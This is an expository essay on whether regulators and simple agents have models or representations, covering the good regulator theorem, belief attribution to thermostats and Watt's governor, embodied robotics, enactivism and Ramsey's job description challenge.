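A small thermostat illustrates what the theorem provides. It has two states, on and off. In each step, the temperature rises one degree if the heater is on and falls one degree if it is off. The sensor then reads "cold" at 20 degrees or below and "hot" at 21 or above. A cold reading puts the thermostat in the on state, and a hot reading in the off state. The good range is 19 to 22 degrees.

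If the thermostat is on at 19, the room warms to 20, the sensor reads cold and the heater stays on. The room then warms to 21 and the heater goes off. The room cools to 20, the heater comes on again, and the system alternates between 20 and 21 forever. If the thermostat starts in the off state at 22, it falls into the same cycle. So the four pairs (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 22) form a regulating set, and there are others:

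| Regulating set | Belief when on | Belief when off |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest | 20 | 21 |
| The four pairs above | 19 or 20 | 21 or 22 |
| The largest | 19, 20 or 21 | 20, 21 or 22 |

We can check the middle row against the consistency condition. The belief assigned to the on state is that the room is at 19 or 20. Heating will take the room to 20 or 21. If the sensor then reads cold, the room must be at 20, which fits the belief for the on state. If it reads hot, the room must be at 21, which fits the belief for the off state. After a cold reading, a perfect reasoner would know that the temperature was exactly 20, but the definition allows the thermostat to forget this and return to "19 or 20".

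There are nine regulating sets, so the same device in the same room can have nine different sets of beliefs. With the smallest regulating set, its beliefs always specify the exact temperature, while with the largest, they leave both 20 and 21 possible in either state.

This is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the system reaches its cycle between 20 and 21 within two steps of any starting point in the largest set, and all nine descriptions are true from then on. They differ in how much knowledge they attribute to the thermostat. If we have to choose, we can apply McCarthy's rule of preferring the fewest beliefs and pick the largest set, which attributes the least knowledge.

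The largest set also better explains what the thermostat does. If the thermostat believes the room is at 19, 20 or 21, it has to heat, because otherwise the temperature might fall to 18. If it is certain the room is at 20, the temperature will stay in the good range for the next step whether or not the thermostat heats, so the belief doesn't explain why it heats.

### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop has only one state, so it can have only one belief, which never changes. Suppose that a strong enough gust would push the door past it. Then in every environment state in the regulating set, the door is open and no such gust will ever come. By the theorem, the doorstop can count as believing this. The content of this belief comes entirely from the environment.

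*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* contrasts the doorstop with a detective who examines clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. Suppose there are four suspects and a train ticket clears two of them. Seeing the ticket changes the detective's internal state, and the set of people she believes might be guilty shrinks from four to two. A different ticket would have left her in a different state with a different belief. The paper suggests that her model is non-trivial because she is closely "intertwined" with her environment, but it doesn't define the term precisely. The thermostat is somewhere between the doorstop and the detective, because its beliefs change with the evidence but it has only two of them.

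### Two definitions of a trivial model

The doorstop's interpretation is trivial because its beliefs don't depend on its state. Baltieri and colleagues define triviality differently. They start with a model in the sense of a homomorphism, which maps a whole system to a simpler one. The model is trivial if the whole system splits into two parts, the model and everything else, and neither affects the other. If $m$ is the state of the model and $f$ is the state of everything else, and there are no outside inputs, the system changes according to

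$$(m, f) \;\to\; (M(m),\, F(f))$$

Here $M$ and $F$ are separate rules. Knowing how the model changes tells us nothing about the rest, because the two aren't coupled.

The doorstop is trivial by both definitions if we treat it as a part with only one state. But the definitions can give different results. Suppose someone sets a watch by the town clock and takes it home, and both keep perfect time. If we count agreement between them as success, the pairs of states in which they agree form a regulating set. When the watch shows three, we attribute to it the belief that the clock shows three, and an hour later, the belief that the clock shows four. These beliefs vary with the watch's state, so they aren't trivial in the first sense. But the watch and the clock don't affect each other, so the watch is a trivial model of the two of them in the second sense.

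The disagreement can also go the other way. If we glue a thermometer to a doorstop, the combined object is coupled to the air, because its state changes with the temperature. But an observer who cares only about the door can pair every thermometer reading with the same set of safe conditions, so the belief the observer attributes to the object doesn't change with the reading.

The first definition therefore depends on the interpretation, and the second on how the system is built. The watch carries information about the clock only because somebody synchronised them. If the town moved its clock forward, the watch would still show the old time. Coupling matters more than whether the beliefs vary for explaining how a system keeps track of its surroundings.

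### What the observer chooses

The theorem doesn't determine where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, or which regulating set to use, so an observer who uses it has to choose all three.

The choice of goal matters most. If we count every possible situation as success, everything is a good regulator, because the set of all pairs is a regulating set. Every object then has a model, in which it believes that anything might be the case.

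Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that similar problems affect attempts to measure whether AI systems have goals. They discuss a measure under which a mouse has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. A stone in the mouse's place would seem to have the goal too, since it can't move and so is doing as well as it can. A rule that nothing can have a goal it can't affect may exclude the stone. But if the cheese is a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how we set up the problem. We also have to choose between many goals, such as reaching this piece of cheese, reaching any cheese, or not being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

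The observer can also change the environment. If someone connects our thermostat to a pump, so that the on state raises the pressure in a tank by one unit, the same two states become beliefs about pressure. The theorem requires only that the device would regulate the tank if somebody connected it, so the tank doesn't have to exist.

When a candle burns under a thermostat in a freezing room, the thermostat's belief is false if it is about the room but true if it is about the air next to the sensor. Nothing in the metal strip determines which of these it is about, although the designer's intentions might.

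Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, describe a machine that counts how often it receives each of two inputs. We can interpret it as estimating a coin's bias, which could have any value, or as deciding between two particular biases, for which it needs only the difference between the counts. Suppose it has counted seven heads and four tails. Both interpretations apply to this same internal state. Under the first, if all biases were equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the chance of heads is now 8/13, or about 62%. Under the second, if the chance of heads was equally likely to be one third or two thirds at the start, the odds are now eight to one in favour of two thirds.

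### What the system settles

Once the observer has chosen an environment and a goal, how the system works limits what the observer can say about it. If the thermostat is wired in reverse, it heats when the sensor reads hot, and the temperature drifts below 19 or above 22 from every starting point in the good range. There is then no regulating set, so the theorem provides no basis for attributing to this device beliefs that go with the goal.

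The original thermostat, by contrast, can't have a trivial interpretation, which would give it the same belief in both states. That belief would include some highest temperature, but if the heater is on at that temperature, the room gets warmer than the belief allows. So all nine interpretations give the thermostat different beliefs in its two states. The pattern is real to the extent that the observer can choose among the nine but can't choose one in which the thermostat's state is irrelevant to the temperature.

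Virgo and colleagues prove a related result for machines that may behave randomly. If any input can take the machine from any state to any other, it can have only trivial beliefs. This is because the machine should hold one particular belief after a given input, but it might end up in any of its states, so all the states must have the same belief.

This is a real constraint, but it may be too strict. Suppose our thermostat has a one-in-a-billion chance of switching to the wrong state after any reading. Every transition is then possible, so under this definition the thermostat has no non-trivial beliefs, although it heats the room just as well. The paper covers only exact reasoning but suggests that similar conditions should exist for approximate reasoning, which any real device would need.

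### Does the interpretation explain anything?

Conant and Ashby thought their theorem gave engineers a reason to start by building a model. The 2025 theorem doesn't support this advice, as its paper says, because an engineer can make a good doorstop without thinking about models.

Attributing beliefs to a regulator also can't explain why it succeeds. To write down the beliefs, we first need a regulating set, and to find one we need to know that the system will stay in the good set. The beliefs then restate this fact. The restatement might still be useful in some cases, as McCarthy's question about his heating was.

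McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, reach a similar limit by a different method. They look only at a system's behaviour and ask which combinations of beliefs and goals would make it optimal, where the goal is to make some event as likely as possible. They find that every system has at least one such interpretation. Any system that behaves deterministically also has one under which its actual behaviour is the only optimal behaviour, because the system is taken to believe that it will lose all chance of success if it ever does anything else. For example, a doorstop can be interpreted as staying still because it believes that moving would end its chance of success.

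So we can't discover which systems are agents by checking which ones have an interpretation. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge one interpretation better than another, and that it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and other resources. This would fit Wentworth's argument, in which a shortage of memory forces a regulator to keep a useful summary.

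Their work also shows that beliefs inferred from behaviour can be hard to separate from goals. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. On its first step, it has a 90% chance of succeeding and landing in room X, and otherwise it fails and lands in room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. The agent should choose B, because it has nothing left to gain if it is in X. An observer who sees this choice can describe the agent as certain that it is in Y, although the probability of that is only 10%.

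*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* suggests three ways to reduce the observer's role: studying every possible boundary and goal, scoring the choices numerically, or using biology to favour some of them. For example, the good set for a living thing could contain all the states in which it still exists. The biological approach is the most promising for organisms, because staying alive matters to an organism whether or not anyone is observing it. It doesn't help with thermostats, whose goals come from the people who use them.

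### The free energy principle

A parallel dispute concerns the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how systems maintain themselves. According to the principle, the internal states of such a system encode probabilities about the world outside it. Its proponents apply this claim to brains and, as McGregor and colleagues note, to nonliving physical systems.

Critics say that this confuses a scientist's model of an organism with a model the organism itself has. A scientist can describe an organism with equations in which its internal states match probabilities about its surroundings, but it doesn't follow that the organism has a model of its surroundings. The model might belong only to the scientist, as the biologists' equations for *E. coli* do.

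One reply from the principle's defenders is that it is indeed a scientist's map, but a map of things that behave as if they carried maps themselves. Another reply uses the distinction between being a model and having one, from the commentary on Watt's governor, with new predictions as the test of having one. The first reply relies mostly on the phrase "as if", which also applies to a thermostat. The second is stronger because it specifies what would count as evidence.

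The 2025 theorem has much in common with the free energy principle, and came partly from an attempt to interpret one version of it. But the theorem avoids the critics' charge because its paper states openly that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system. Work on the free energy principle usually looks for a single, privileged set of beliefs about the environment the system is actually in. The principle also assumes, as Virgo and colleagues point out, that the overall statistics of the system and its environment don't change over time. The theorem requires neither this assumption nor a privileged set of beliefs, so it covers more cases but provides less information about each.

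### Verdicts on the six systems

If models are attributed by an observer, all six systems can have one, provided we name something each system succeeds at. The systems differ in how much the attributed beliefs depend on their states. The observer attributes one trivial belief to the doorstop and two beliefs about the temperature to the thermostat. Watt's governor is given a range of beliefs about the engine, which change as its arms rise and fall.

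The theorem is harder to apply to *E. coli*, because the bacterium tumbles at random and the theorem covers only deterministic systems. An observer can get around this by treating the random molecular events that trigger a tumble as part of the environment. The observer can then interpret the cell's methylation level as encoding beliefs about the background concentration of food.

Each row of the noughts-and-crosses table corresponds to one sequence of moves and therefore to one position, so the program always has a true and complete belief about the board. A player who worked out every move would have the same beliefs about the board, and the theorem doesn't distinguish the program from that player.

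The rat that takes the short cut believes that the food is in a certain place. A rat that only follows its old route also has beliefs, as long as the route leads to food. Under the theorem, both are regulators with models. Dennett's test separates them, because the first rat's belief about the food's location predicts which new path it will take when the old one is blocked, and a description of its habits does not.

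## Behaviour without any model

If an observer can attribute a model to anything that succeeds, the attribution doesn't show that any part of the system functions as a model. Some roboticists and philosophers think that much intelligent behaviour comes from systems with no such part. They accept that scientists can describe these systems in terms of beliefs, but they deny that a system needs an internal stand-in for its surroundings, as they are or as they might become, when it can respond to them directly.

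### Vehicles and layered robots

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg gave very simple examples in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about small carts. One cart has a left and a right light sensor at the front and two motors, each driving a rear wheel. Each sensor is wired to the motor on the opposite side, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor runs.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the left, so that the left sensor receives 6 units of light and the right sensor 4. Because the wires are crossed, the right wheel turns faster than the left, and the cart swings left, towards the lamp. Once the lamp is straight ahead, the wheels turn at the same speed and the cart accelerates until it hits the lamp. If we uncross the wires, so that each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the cart turns away from the lamp and slows down as less light reaches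 its sensors.

Braitenberg remarked that the first cart looks aggressive and the second afraid. Each cart has only two wires and retains nothing once the light is gone, but someone who saw only its behaviour might suppose that it works out where the lamp is and plans a course. Braitenberg thought this mistake was common. It is easier to build a mechanism that behaves interestingly than to guess the mechanism from its behaviour, and people who guess tend to overestimate its complexity.

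The roboticist Rodney Brooks built real machines in a similar spirit and defended the approach in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". Many robots of the time used their sensors to build a model of the room, planned with it and then moved. Brooks instead built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and produced a complete behaviour by itself. One robot had a ring of sonar sensors. Its bottom layer treated every nearby object as pushing the robot away, added up the pushes and moved the robot accordingly. A second layer picked a new random heading about every ten seconds, while the bottom layer steered the robot around obstacles. A third layer chose a distant place and drove the robot towards it, correcting the course when the bottom layer had pushed the robot aside. All three ran at once, and none sent a description of the room to a central planner.

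Brooks argued that sensing and moving are probably the harder part of intelligence, because they took far longer to evolve than language and reasoning. He also thought that AI researchers were doing this part for their programs. A program might work out how to reach some bananas after being told that people can sit and stand on chairs, but its programmers had already decided which facts about the chair mattered. He concluded from his work on robots that explicit models get in the way, and that it is better to "use the world as its own model". A robot that relies on a stored floor plan will hit a chair that somebody has moved unless it keeps checking the room, in which case it may not need the plan.

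Brooks allowed "partial models of the world", but critics took him to be rejecting all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history that shares his paper's title, quotes his reply that this was never his claim. He did reject explicit representations of goals and the traditional requirement that a robot's model match the world object by object. His third layer seems to need a partial model, since it has to keep track of where the robot is going while the bottom layer diverts it. The robots are good evidence that a machine can get around a room without a detailed central model, but not that it can do so without any internal state about the room.

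### Van Gelder's argument from the governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder went further in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). He first imagined how a computer might control a steam engine. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the required change in pressure and how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. Each step needs a number that stands for something, such as the current speed, and passes it to the next.

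Watt's governor has no such steps. The arms and the engine affect each other all the time, and Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, give the standard equations for how they do it. If $\psi$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, then

$$\frac{d^2\psi}{dt^2} = n^2\omega^2\sin\psi\cos\psi - \frac{g}{l}\sin\psi - \frac{b}{m}\frac{d\psi}{dt}$$

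$$I\,\frac{d\omega}{dt} = k\cos\psi - G$$

In the first equation, the engine's speed throws the arms outwards, gravity pulls them back and friction slows them. The gear ratio is $n$, gravity is $g$, the length of the arms is $l$, friction is $b$ and the mass of each ball is $m$. In the second, the engine speeds up when the drive from the steam, $k\cos\psi$, exceeds the load $G$. The drive gets weaker as the arms rise, and $I$ is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed. The engine's speed and the angle of the arms therefore each affect how the other changes.

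Suppose the engine is running steadily with the arms at 60° and the load increases by 10%. If there is enough friction to damp the swings, the arms settle at about 57° and the engine runs about 5% slower. Until then, the heavy balls lag behind changes in the engine's speed, so the same speed can occur with different arm angles.

Van Gelder accepted that a representation is a state that stands in for something and thereby enables a system to behave appropriately towards it, but he denied that the arm angle stands in for the speed. He pointed out that ordinary explanations of the governor never mention representations, so calling the angle one adds nothing useful. He also argued that a correlation between angle and speed wouldn't make the angle a representation, and that the two correlate properly only when the engine has settled, because the angle lags behind the speed. His main reason was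 that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other's behaviour, a relationship he thought too subtle for the concept of representation to capture.

### Bechtel's reply

The philosopher William Bechtel answered each of these points in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). He held that representation involves what is represented, the state that represents it, and a user that relies on that state. In the governor, these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms, and the valve. The flywheel's speed can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form that the valve mechanism could use. Bechtel thought that explanations of the governor don't mention representation only because the device is so simple that most people immediately see the connection between the arms and the speed. Someone who didn't understand the governor would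 first need to be told that the arms register the speed.

This also answers the objection that correlation isn't enough, because Bechtel requires a user as well. He replied to the point about lag that a representation can be late and therefore slightly wrong. He also saw no reason why a state can't stand in for something that it affects. A ship's compass is similar. Its needle may lag when the ship turns, and it affects the ship's course because the helmsman reads it, but it still indicates the ship's heading.

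Bechtel is right about the lag and the mutual influence, but less convincing about explanation. We can predict everything the governor does by saying that the arms rise when the engine speeds up and that rising arms close the valve, without adding that the angle stands in for the speed. The equations also make it unclear what the angle stands for. When the engine has settled, $\cos\psi = G/k$, so the angle indicates the load as well as the speed. The valve has to supply enough steam to carry that load, so we could equally say that it uses the angle as a stand-in for the load. Bechtel could reply that Watt put the arms there to register speed, but then what the angle represents depends on Watt's intentions.

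*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people are uncomfortable calling the angle of the arms a representation mainly because the parts of the governor push and pull on each other. If an engineer replaced the arms with a sensor that sent a small voltage to a motor on the valve, many people would probably be happier to say that the voltage represents the speed, though it would do the same job. The philosopher Alistair Isaac thinks opponents of representation rely too much on intuitions about devices as simple as the governor. He recommends comparing minds with analogue computers such as the MONIAC, which modelled a national economy with flowing water. Like the governor, the MONIAC is a physical system that changes continuously, but explaining what it does requires saying what the water represents.

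Van Gelder's broader position was more moderate than his argument about the governor suggests. Bechtel quotes van Gelder and Robert Port as allowing that systems like the governor can store knowledge, and that many aspects of them can count as representations. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), van Gelder presents the claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems as an open empirical hypothesis. The governor could at most illustrate this claim, since nobody considers it a cognitive agent.

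### The governor as an inference machine

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg tried the opposite approach and described the governor as an agent that makes inferences. They use active inference, a theory associated with the free energy principle, in which an agent reduces the errors in its predictions both by revising its estimates and by acting on the world. The governor observes the angle of its arms and acts by moving the valve. It has what the theory calls a generative model, which specifies how its observations arise:

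$$\psi = x + z, \qquad x' = -\alpha(x - \psi_0) + w$$

The angle $\psi$ is a hidden state of the engine, $x$, plus noise $z$. Random disturbances $w$ disturb $x$, but it drifts back towards $\psi_0$, the angle at which the arms settle under the current load. The larger $\alpha$ is, the faster $x$ returns.

The governor's estimate $\mu$ of the hidden state is then a compromise between what it observes and what it expects. It follows from their equations that, if the arms are held at a fixed angle, the estimate settles at

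$$\mu = \frac{\pi_z\,\psi + \pi_w\alpha^2\,\psi_0}{\pi_z + \pi_w\alpha^2}$$

where $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w$ are the reliability of the observation and of the expected drift. Suppose these are equal, the arms are at 50° and $\psi_0$ is 60°. With $\alpha = 1$ the estimate is 55°, and with $\alpha = 10$ it is 59.9°. Baltieri and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is very large, so the estimate hardly moves from $\psi_0$ whatever the arms do. The governor can then reduce its error only by acting, and it moves the valve in proportion to $\psi - \psi_0$. This reproduces the usual equation for how the engine's speed changes near equilibrium.

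People who think that all successful control involves a model can cite this result, since the best-known example of control without representation fits the mathematics of inference. Their opponents can reply that if even a governor fits, the fit proves very little. Baltieri and colleagues lean towards the opponents' reading. They regard the generative model as an implicit description for an observer, and they warn that a theory that applies to virtually any system may explain little about cognition. They also point out that we could equally treat the engine as the agent, acting to control what it observes of the governor.

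The details also support the sceptics. When $\alpha$ is very large, the governor's estimate practically equals its expectation, so the estimate doesn't follow the arms. The expected angle also depends on the load, which is outside the governor. The redescription is useful as mathematics, but it doesn't identify any part of the device that keeps an estimate.

### An evolved agent that tells circles from diamonds

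Sorting objects into categories looks more like thinking than controlling an engine does. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer studied a simulated agent that distinguishes circles from diamonds. A circle or a diamond falls while the agent moves left and right along the ground. The agent must end up underneath circles and away from diamonds. It senses the object only through seven rays, each of which detects how far away the object is in one direction.

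The rays feed a small neural network, with five interconnected neurons between the sensors and the two neurons that drive the agent left and right. Each neuron's activity $y_i$ changes continuously:

$$\tau_i\frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that limits each neuron's output, $\theta_j$ is a bias and $I_i$ is input from the sensors. The time constant $\tau_i$ sets how slowly the neuron responds. Because the neurons respond gradually and feed back into one another, the agent's behaviour can depend on what it sensed earlier. Beer chose the connection strengths and other parameters by simulated evolution, keeping and varying the networks that did best, instead of designing a circle detector himself.

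The successful agent first moves under the object, then scans back and forth across it, then stays put or moves away. To find out when it decides, Beer switched the shape partway through the fall. The agent responded to the new shape if the switch came early and to the old shape if it came late, but there was no single moment of decision in between. He then analysed the network, the body and the falling object together as one dynamical system. For each shape and position, he worked out where the network's activity was heading and traced how the agent's movements changed what it sensed next. This explained how the agent sorts the objects without treating any neuron as standing for "circle".

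The analysis shows that we can explain a simple kind of categorisation without mentioning representations. It doesn't prove that there aren't any, since an explanation can leave out something that is there. Baltieri and colleagues place Beer's later work with Paul Williams among studies that treat informational and dynamical descriptions as complementary. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* cites Braitenberg and Beer for apparent counterexamples to Conant and Ashby's theorem, and resolves them by allowing trivial models.

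### Covariation without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue more generally in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that basic minds, including those of most animals, have no representational content. Enactivists hold that minds consist in an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, but many of them still allow some role for representation.

Hutto and Myin argue that a tide table has content because it can be wrong, while wet sand has none because it can't be. Scientific accounts of the mind usually start from information in the sense of covariation, where one thing varies reliably with another, as wet sand does with the tide. If an animal's nervous system has only covariation to work with, then on this view it has no content either, however useful the covariation is. Hutto and Myin think content appears only with language and other shared practices that have standards of correctness.

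The usual reply is that evolution supplies the missing standard of correctness. Firing in a frog's visual system has the function of helping it catch flies, so the firing is in error when the frog snaps at a pellet. Hutto and Myin agree that evolution explains why the frog responds to flies, but they don't think it settles whether the firing means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", since all three usually came together for the frog's ancestors. The central disagreement is whether biological function can provide content. Their argument still allows that a state that covaries with the surroundings and guides action could be a state model in a loose sense, even if it can't be right or wrong.

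### Representation-hungry problems

The carts, the robot, the governor and Beer's agent all respond only to things that are present and affecting them. In *Doing without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio objected that the governor is a poor test case because the engine's speed acts on it all the time. Braitenberg's cart has the same limitation. If we switch off the lamp, the cart can't drive to where the lamp was.

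Clark and Toribio called two kinds of problem "representation-hungry". The first involves things that are absent, merely possible or nonexistent, such as next week's weather or what would have happened if you had taken the earlier train. The second involves properties with no common physical sign. Stolen goods, for example, can have any appearance, weight or texture, so no simple sensor can pick them out. In both cases nothing in the surroundings directly drives the right response, so Clark and Toribio concluded that something inside the system has to stand in for the missing thing or the property.

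A robot from Brooks's own laboratory gives them some support. In *Integration of Representation into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* (1992), Maja Matarić described a layered robot called Toto that could return to places it had visited. As it followed the walls of an office, it stored landmarks in a network that recorded which ones were adjacent. When someone chose a landmark as the destination, a signal spread through the network from that landmark, and the robot followed it back. The network served as a map, although Toto had no central planner. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* also suggests that having a model, rather than merely being one, may matter for imagination and for thinking about what might have been.

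Anthony Chemero argues in *Radical Embodied Cognitive Science* (2009) that once we have a complete dynamical explanation of a system, describing parts of it as representations tells us nothing more about how it works. He cites a study of imagined action by Iris van Rooij, Raoul Bongers and Pim Haselager (2002), which asked people whether they could reach a distant object with rods of different lengths. The length at which people changed their answer depended on the order in which they saw the rods, and a dynamical model without representations accounted for this pattern. However, people could see the rods and had to imagine only the reaching, so this is a fairly mild case of responding to something absent.

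Jan Degenaar and Myin argue in *Representation-Hunger Reconsidered* (2014) that an animal can respond appropriately to something absent because past encounters with it have changed the animal, and that this change need not be a representation. This works well for habits. A rat can run an old route because training has altered its nervous system, without any stand-in for the food at the end. The account works less well when the animal does something new. If the lasting change can guide a movement the animal has never practised towards a place it can't sense, the change does what Clark and Toribio thought only a stand-in could do. Philosophers discuss this as "decoupling". Bechtel defends representation but thinks sceptics are right to ask in each case whether the more sophisticated kind is necessary, because many tasks that seem to need it may not.

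### Verdicts on the six systems

On this view, the doorstop, the thermostat and the governor have no models, because physical causes alone explain what each one does. On Bechtel's account, however, the governor would represent speed, and the thermostat's strip would presumably represent temperature in the same way.

*E. coli* is a harder case because its methylation level depends on earlier conditions, so the cell isn't responding only to current ones. Defenders of this view can reply that a lagging chemical reaction is no more a representation than the governor's lagging arms are. Hutto and Myin would add that the methylation level covaries with the concentration but has no content.

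The noughts-and-crosses table has no model of the board either, since it never needs to track the position. The symbols in its rows stand for moves, but only to the people who write or use the table.

A rat needs no model to repeat its old route or run towards a lamp. The most difficult case for this view is a rat that takes the short cut for some other reason, because it can't sense the food and has never used the path. Defenders could look for some other feature of the room that guides it. They can also doubt that such rats are common, since most animals in the later experiments didn't take the short cut. If no feature of the room guides the rat, it must retain something from its earlier runs that does, and this is very hard to distinguish from a state model of where the food is.

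## Representation as a job a state must do

Training changes a rat's nervous system whether the rat later takes the short cut or only repeats its old route. *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), by the philosopher William Ramsey, proposes a way to decide which of these changes, if any, count as representations. Ramsey treats "representation" as the name of a job, like "pump". A heart is a pump because of what it does in the body, and a state is a representation only if it serves as one in its system. Anyone who says that a state represents something must explain what this job is and how the state does it. Ramsey calls this the job description challenge.

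### What the challenge asks

According to *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026), Ramsey separates the question of what a state represents from the question of what makes it a representation at all. He thinks the second question is more pressing, but that philosophers have worked mainly on the first.

Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, gives the example of a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Asked how, the physiologist describes the kidney's filtering units and the hormones that control them. This explains filtering well, but nothing it describes is a representation. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), makes a similar point about batteries. We could say that a battery's charge represents how much longer a torch can run, but this adds nothing to what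 we know about the torch, and it might lead researchers to look for a code where there is only stored energy.

Ramsey starts from the everyday idea of a representation, in which Morgan finds three main features. A representation is about something, it can be wrong, and it does what it does partly because of what it is about. Maps and words have these features because people interpret them. Nobody inside the brain interprets its states, so a theory has to explain in mechanical terms how a brain state could have the same features. The usual method is to compare how the state works with how a map works, which would give it the job of a representation, or a relay switch, which would not.

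### Receptors and the firing pin

A receptor is a state that is reliably caused by a condition and triggers a response to it. Neuroscientists often call such states representations, as when they describe cells in a frog's eye as bug detectors. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the most careful version of this idea. A state $V$ indicates a condition $T$ if finding $V$ makes $T$ more likely:

$$P(T \mid V) > P(T)$$

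For Dretske, $V$ represents $T$ if the system also came to use $V$ because $V$ indicates $T$. This can happen through evolution or learning, and others have added design. On this account, the sea's level indicates the moon's position but doesn't represent it, because the level isn't part of any system that uses it for that reason.

Defining a representation as a state that correlates with something and is used because of that correlation doesn't exclude the firing pin of a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, somebody has probably pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths put pins in guns because of this connection. But Facchin takes it as obvious that guns don't represent anything. The pin only passes on the effect of the pull, and on this view all receptors do the same.

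The firing pin is also a problem for Bechtel's account of Watt's governor. On that account, the governor's arms represent speed because they put it into a form that the valve can use. The firing pin likewise puts the pull of a finger into a form that the cartridge can use, and it is hard to see why this would be enough for representation in the governor but not in the gun.

Ramsey also gives the example of an automatic tap, whose infrared sensor does the same job as the handle on an ordinary tap, which is to turn the water on. If all such things are representations, he says, the claim that thinking involves representations becomes the "remarkably boring thesis" that thinking involves states triggered by particular conditions.

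Ramsey also describes someone who plants a tree to shade a certain spot at a certain time of day. This person relies on the connection between the shadow and the sun, but not to find out where the sun is. Someone else could use the same tree as a sundial. He concludes that a system can use a reliable response without using it as a representation.

Morgan replies that this doesn't show that receptors are never representations. People who read the weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella want to stay dry, but they also learn about the rain. Similarly, fruit flies have heat-sensitive neurons that help them stay cool, and the same neurons might inform them about where the heat is. Morgan is right about the logic, but anyone who calls a receptor a representation still has to say what it does beyond triggering a response.

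### What maps do that receptors don't

Ramsey accepts that one kind of state, a structural representation, does the job of representing. Its parts are related to one another as the parts of its target are, and a system uses it because of that likeness. His simplest example is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, so the car follows an S-shaped road that it can't sense. A car with feelers that steered it away from the kerb could follow the same road, but it would be using receptors instead of a structural representation.

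Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, identifies the comparison with maps as a key motivation for this idea. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski turned the comparison into four conditions, which Facchin considers the most demanding account available:

1. The state is structurally similar to its target. Some of its parts correspond to parts of the target, and the relations between them correspond too.
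2. The system uses this similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The state can be decoupled from the target.
4. The system can detect errors in the state.

A street map of a city meets all four conditions. Its points are arranged in the same way as the city's landmarks, and a visitor relies on this arrangement to find a short route. The visitor can plan the route at home, without any contact with the city, and will decide that the map is wrong if it keeps leading to the wrong place.

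The second condition does the most to separate maps from receptors. Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski defend it with an argument that Facchin reports. The metal strip in a thermostat gets longer as the room gets warmer, so the order of its lengths matches the order of the temperatures. Suppose the strip were instead longest at 18 degrees, shortest at 20 and in between at 22. If each length still occurred at its own temperature and triggered the right response, the thermostat would work as well as before. The thermostat therefore doesn't depend on the original strip's likeness to the temperatures, even though that likeness is real.

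If we shuffle the landmarks on a street map, a visitor who relies on it gets lost. Toto, the robot that stored landmarks in a network, would also get lost if we shuffled the links between them. We can therefore say that a system uses the likeness between its map and its surroundings if shuffling the map makes the system fail, even when no one reads the map.

### The rat's map

The standard biological example of an inner map is the set of place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each tuned to a particular place. A single place cell that fires when the rat arrives could just be a receptor for that place. Place-cell activity that corresponds to places where the rat isn't would be better evidence of a map.

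Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found such activity in *Hippocampal place-cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals* (2013). They recorded many place cells at once while rats looked for food in an open arena with a grid of wells. From trial to trial, the food alternated between a fixed "home" well and an unpredictable location. Because the researchers knew where each cell usually fired, they could translate a sequence of firing into a path across the arena. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in brief sequences that traced a path from its current position to the home well. The sequences also predicted the route the rat then took, even when it had not made that journey before.

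This fits the first of Gładziejewski's conditions well, since the order of firing matches the order of places along the path. It partly fits the third, because the rat isn't yet at those places, though it can still see the arena. It plausibly fits the fourth, because a rat that arrives at an empty well could discover a mistake, but the recordings don't show whether it corrects its map.

The second condition is the hardest to establish. The recordings show that the sequences predict the rat's route, but some other process might produce both, so they don't show that the sequences guide the rat. The decisive experiment would be a shuffling test in which researchers changed the path that the sequence traced. If the rat then went to the wrong place, that would show it was using the likeness.

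### Do receptors qualify after all?

Morgan thinks that receptors also count as structural representations once we define the term carefully. Likeness alone can't determine what a map is about, because a rat's map might also match some arrangement of stars in Andromeda. Ramsey answers that the map is about the rat's surroundings because those are what scientists are trying to explain when they posit it. Morgan objects that, on this view, rats' maps weren't about anything definite until scientists studied rats.

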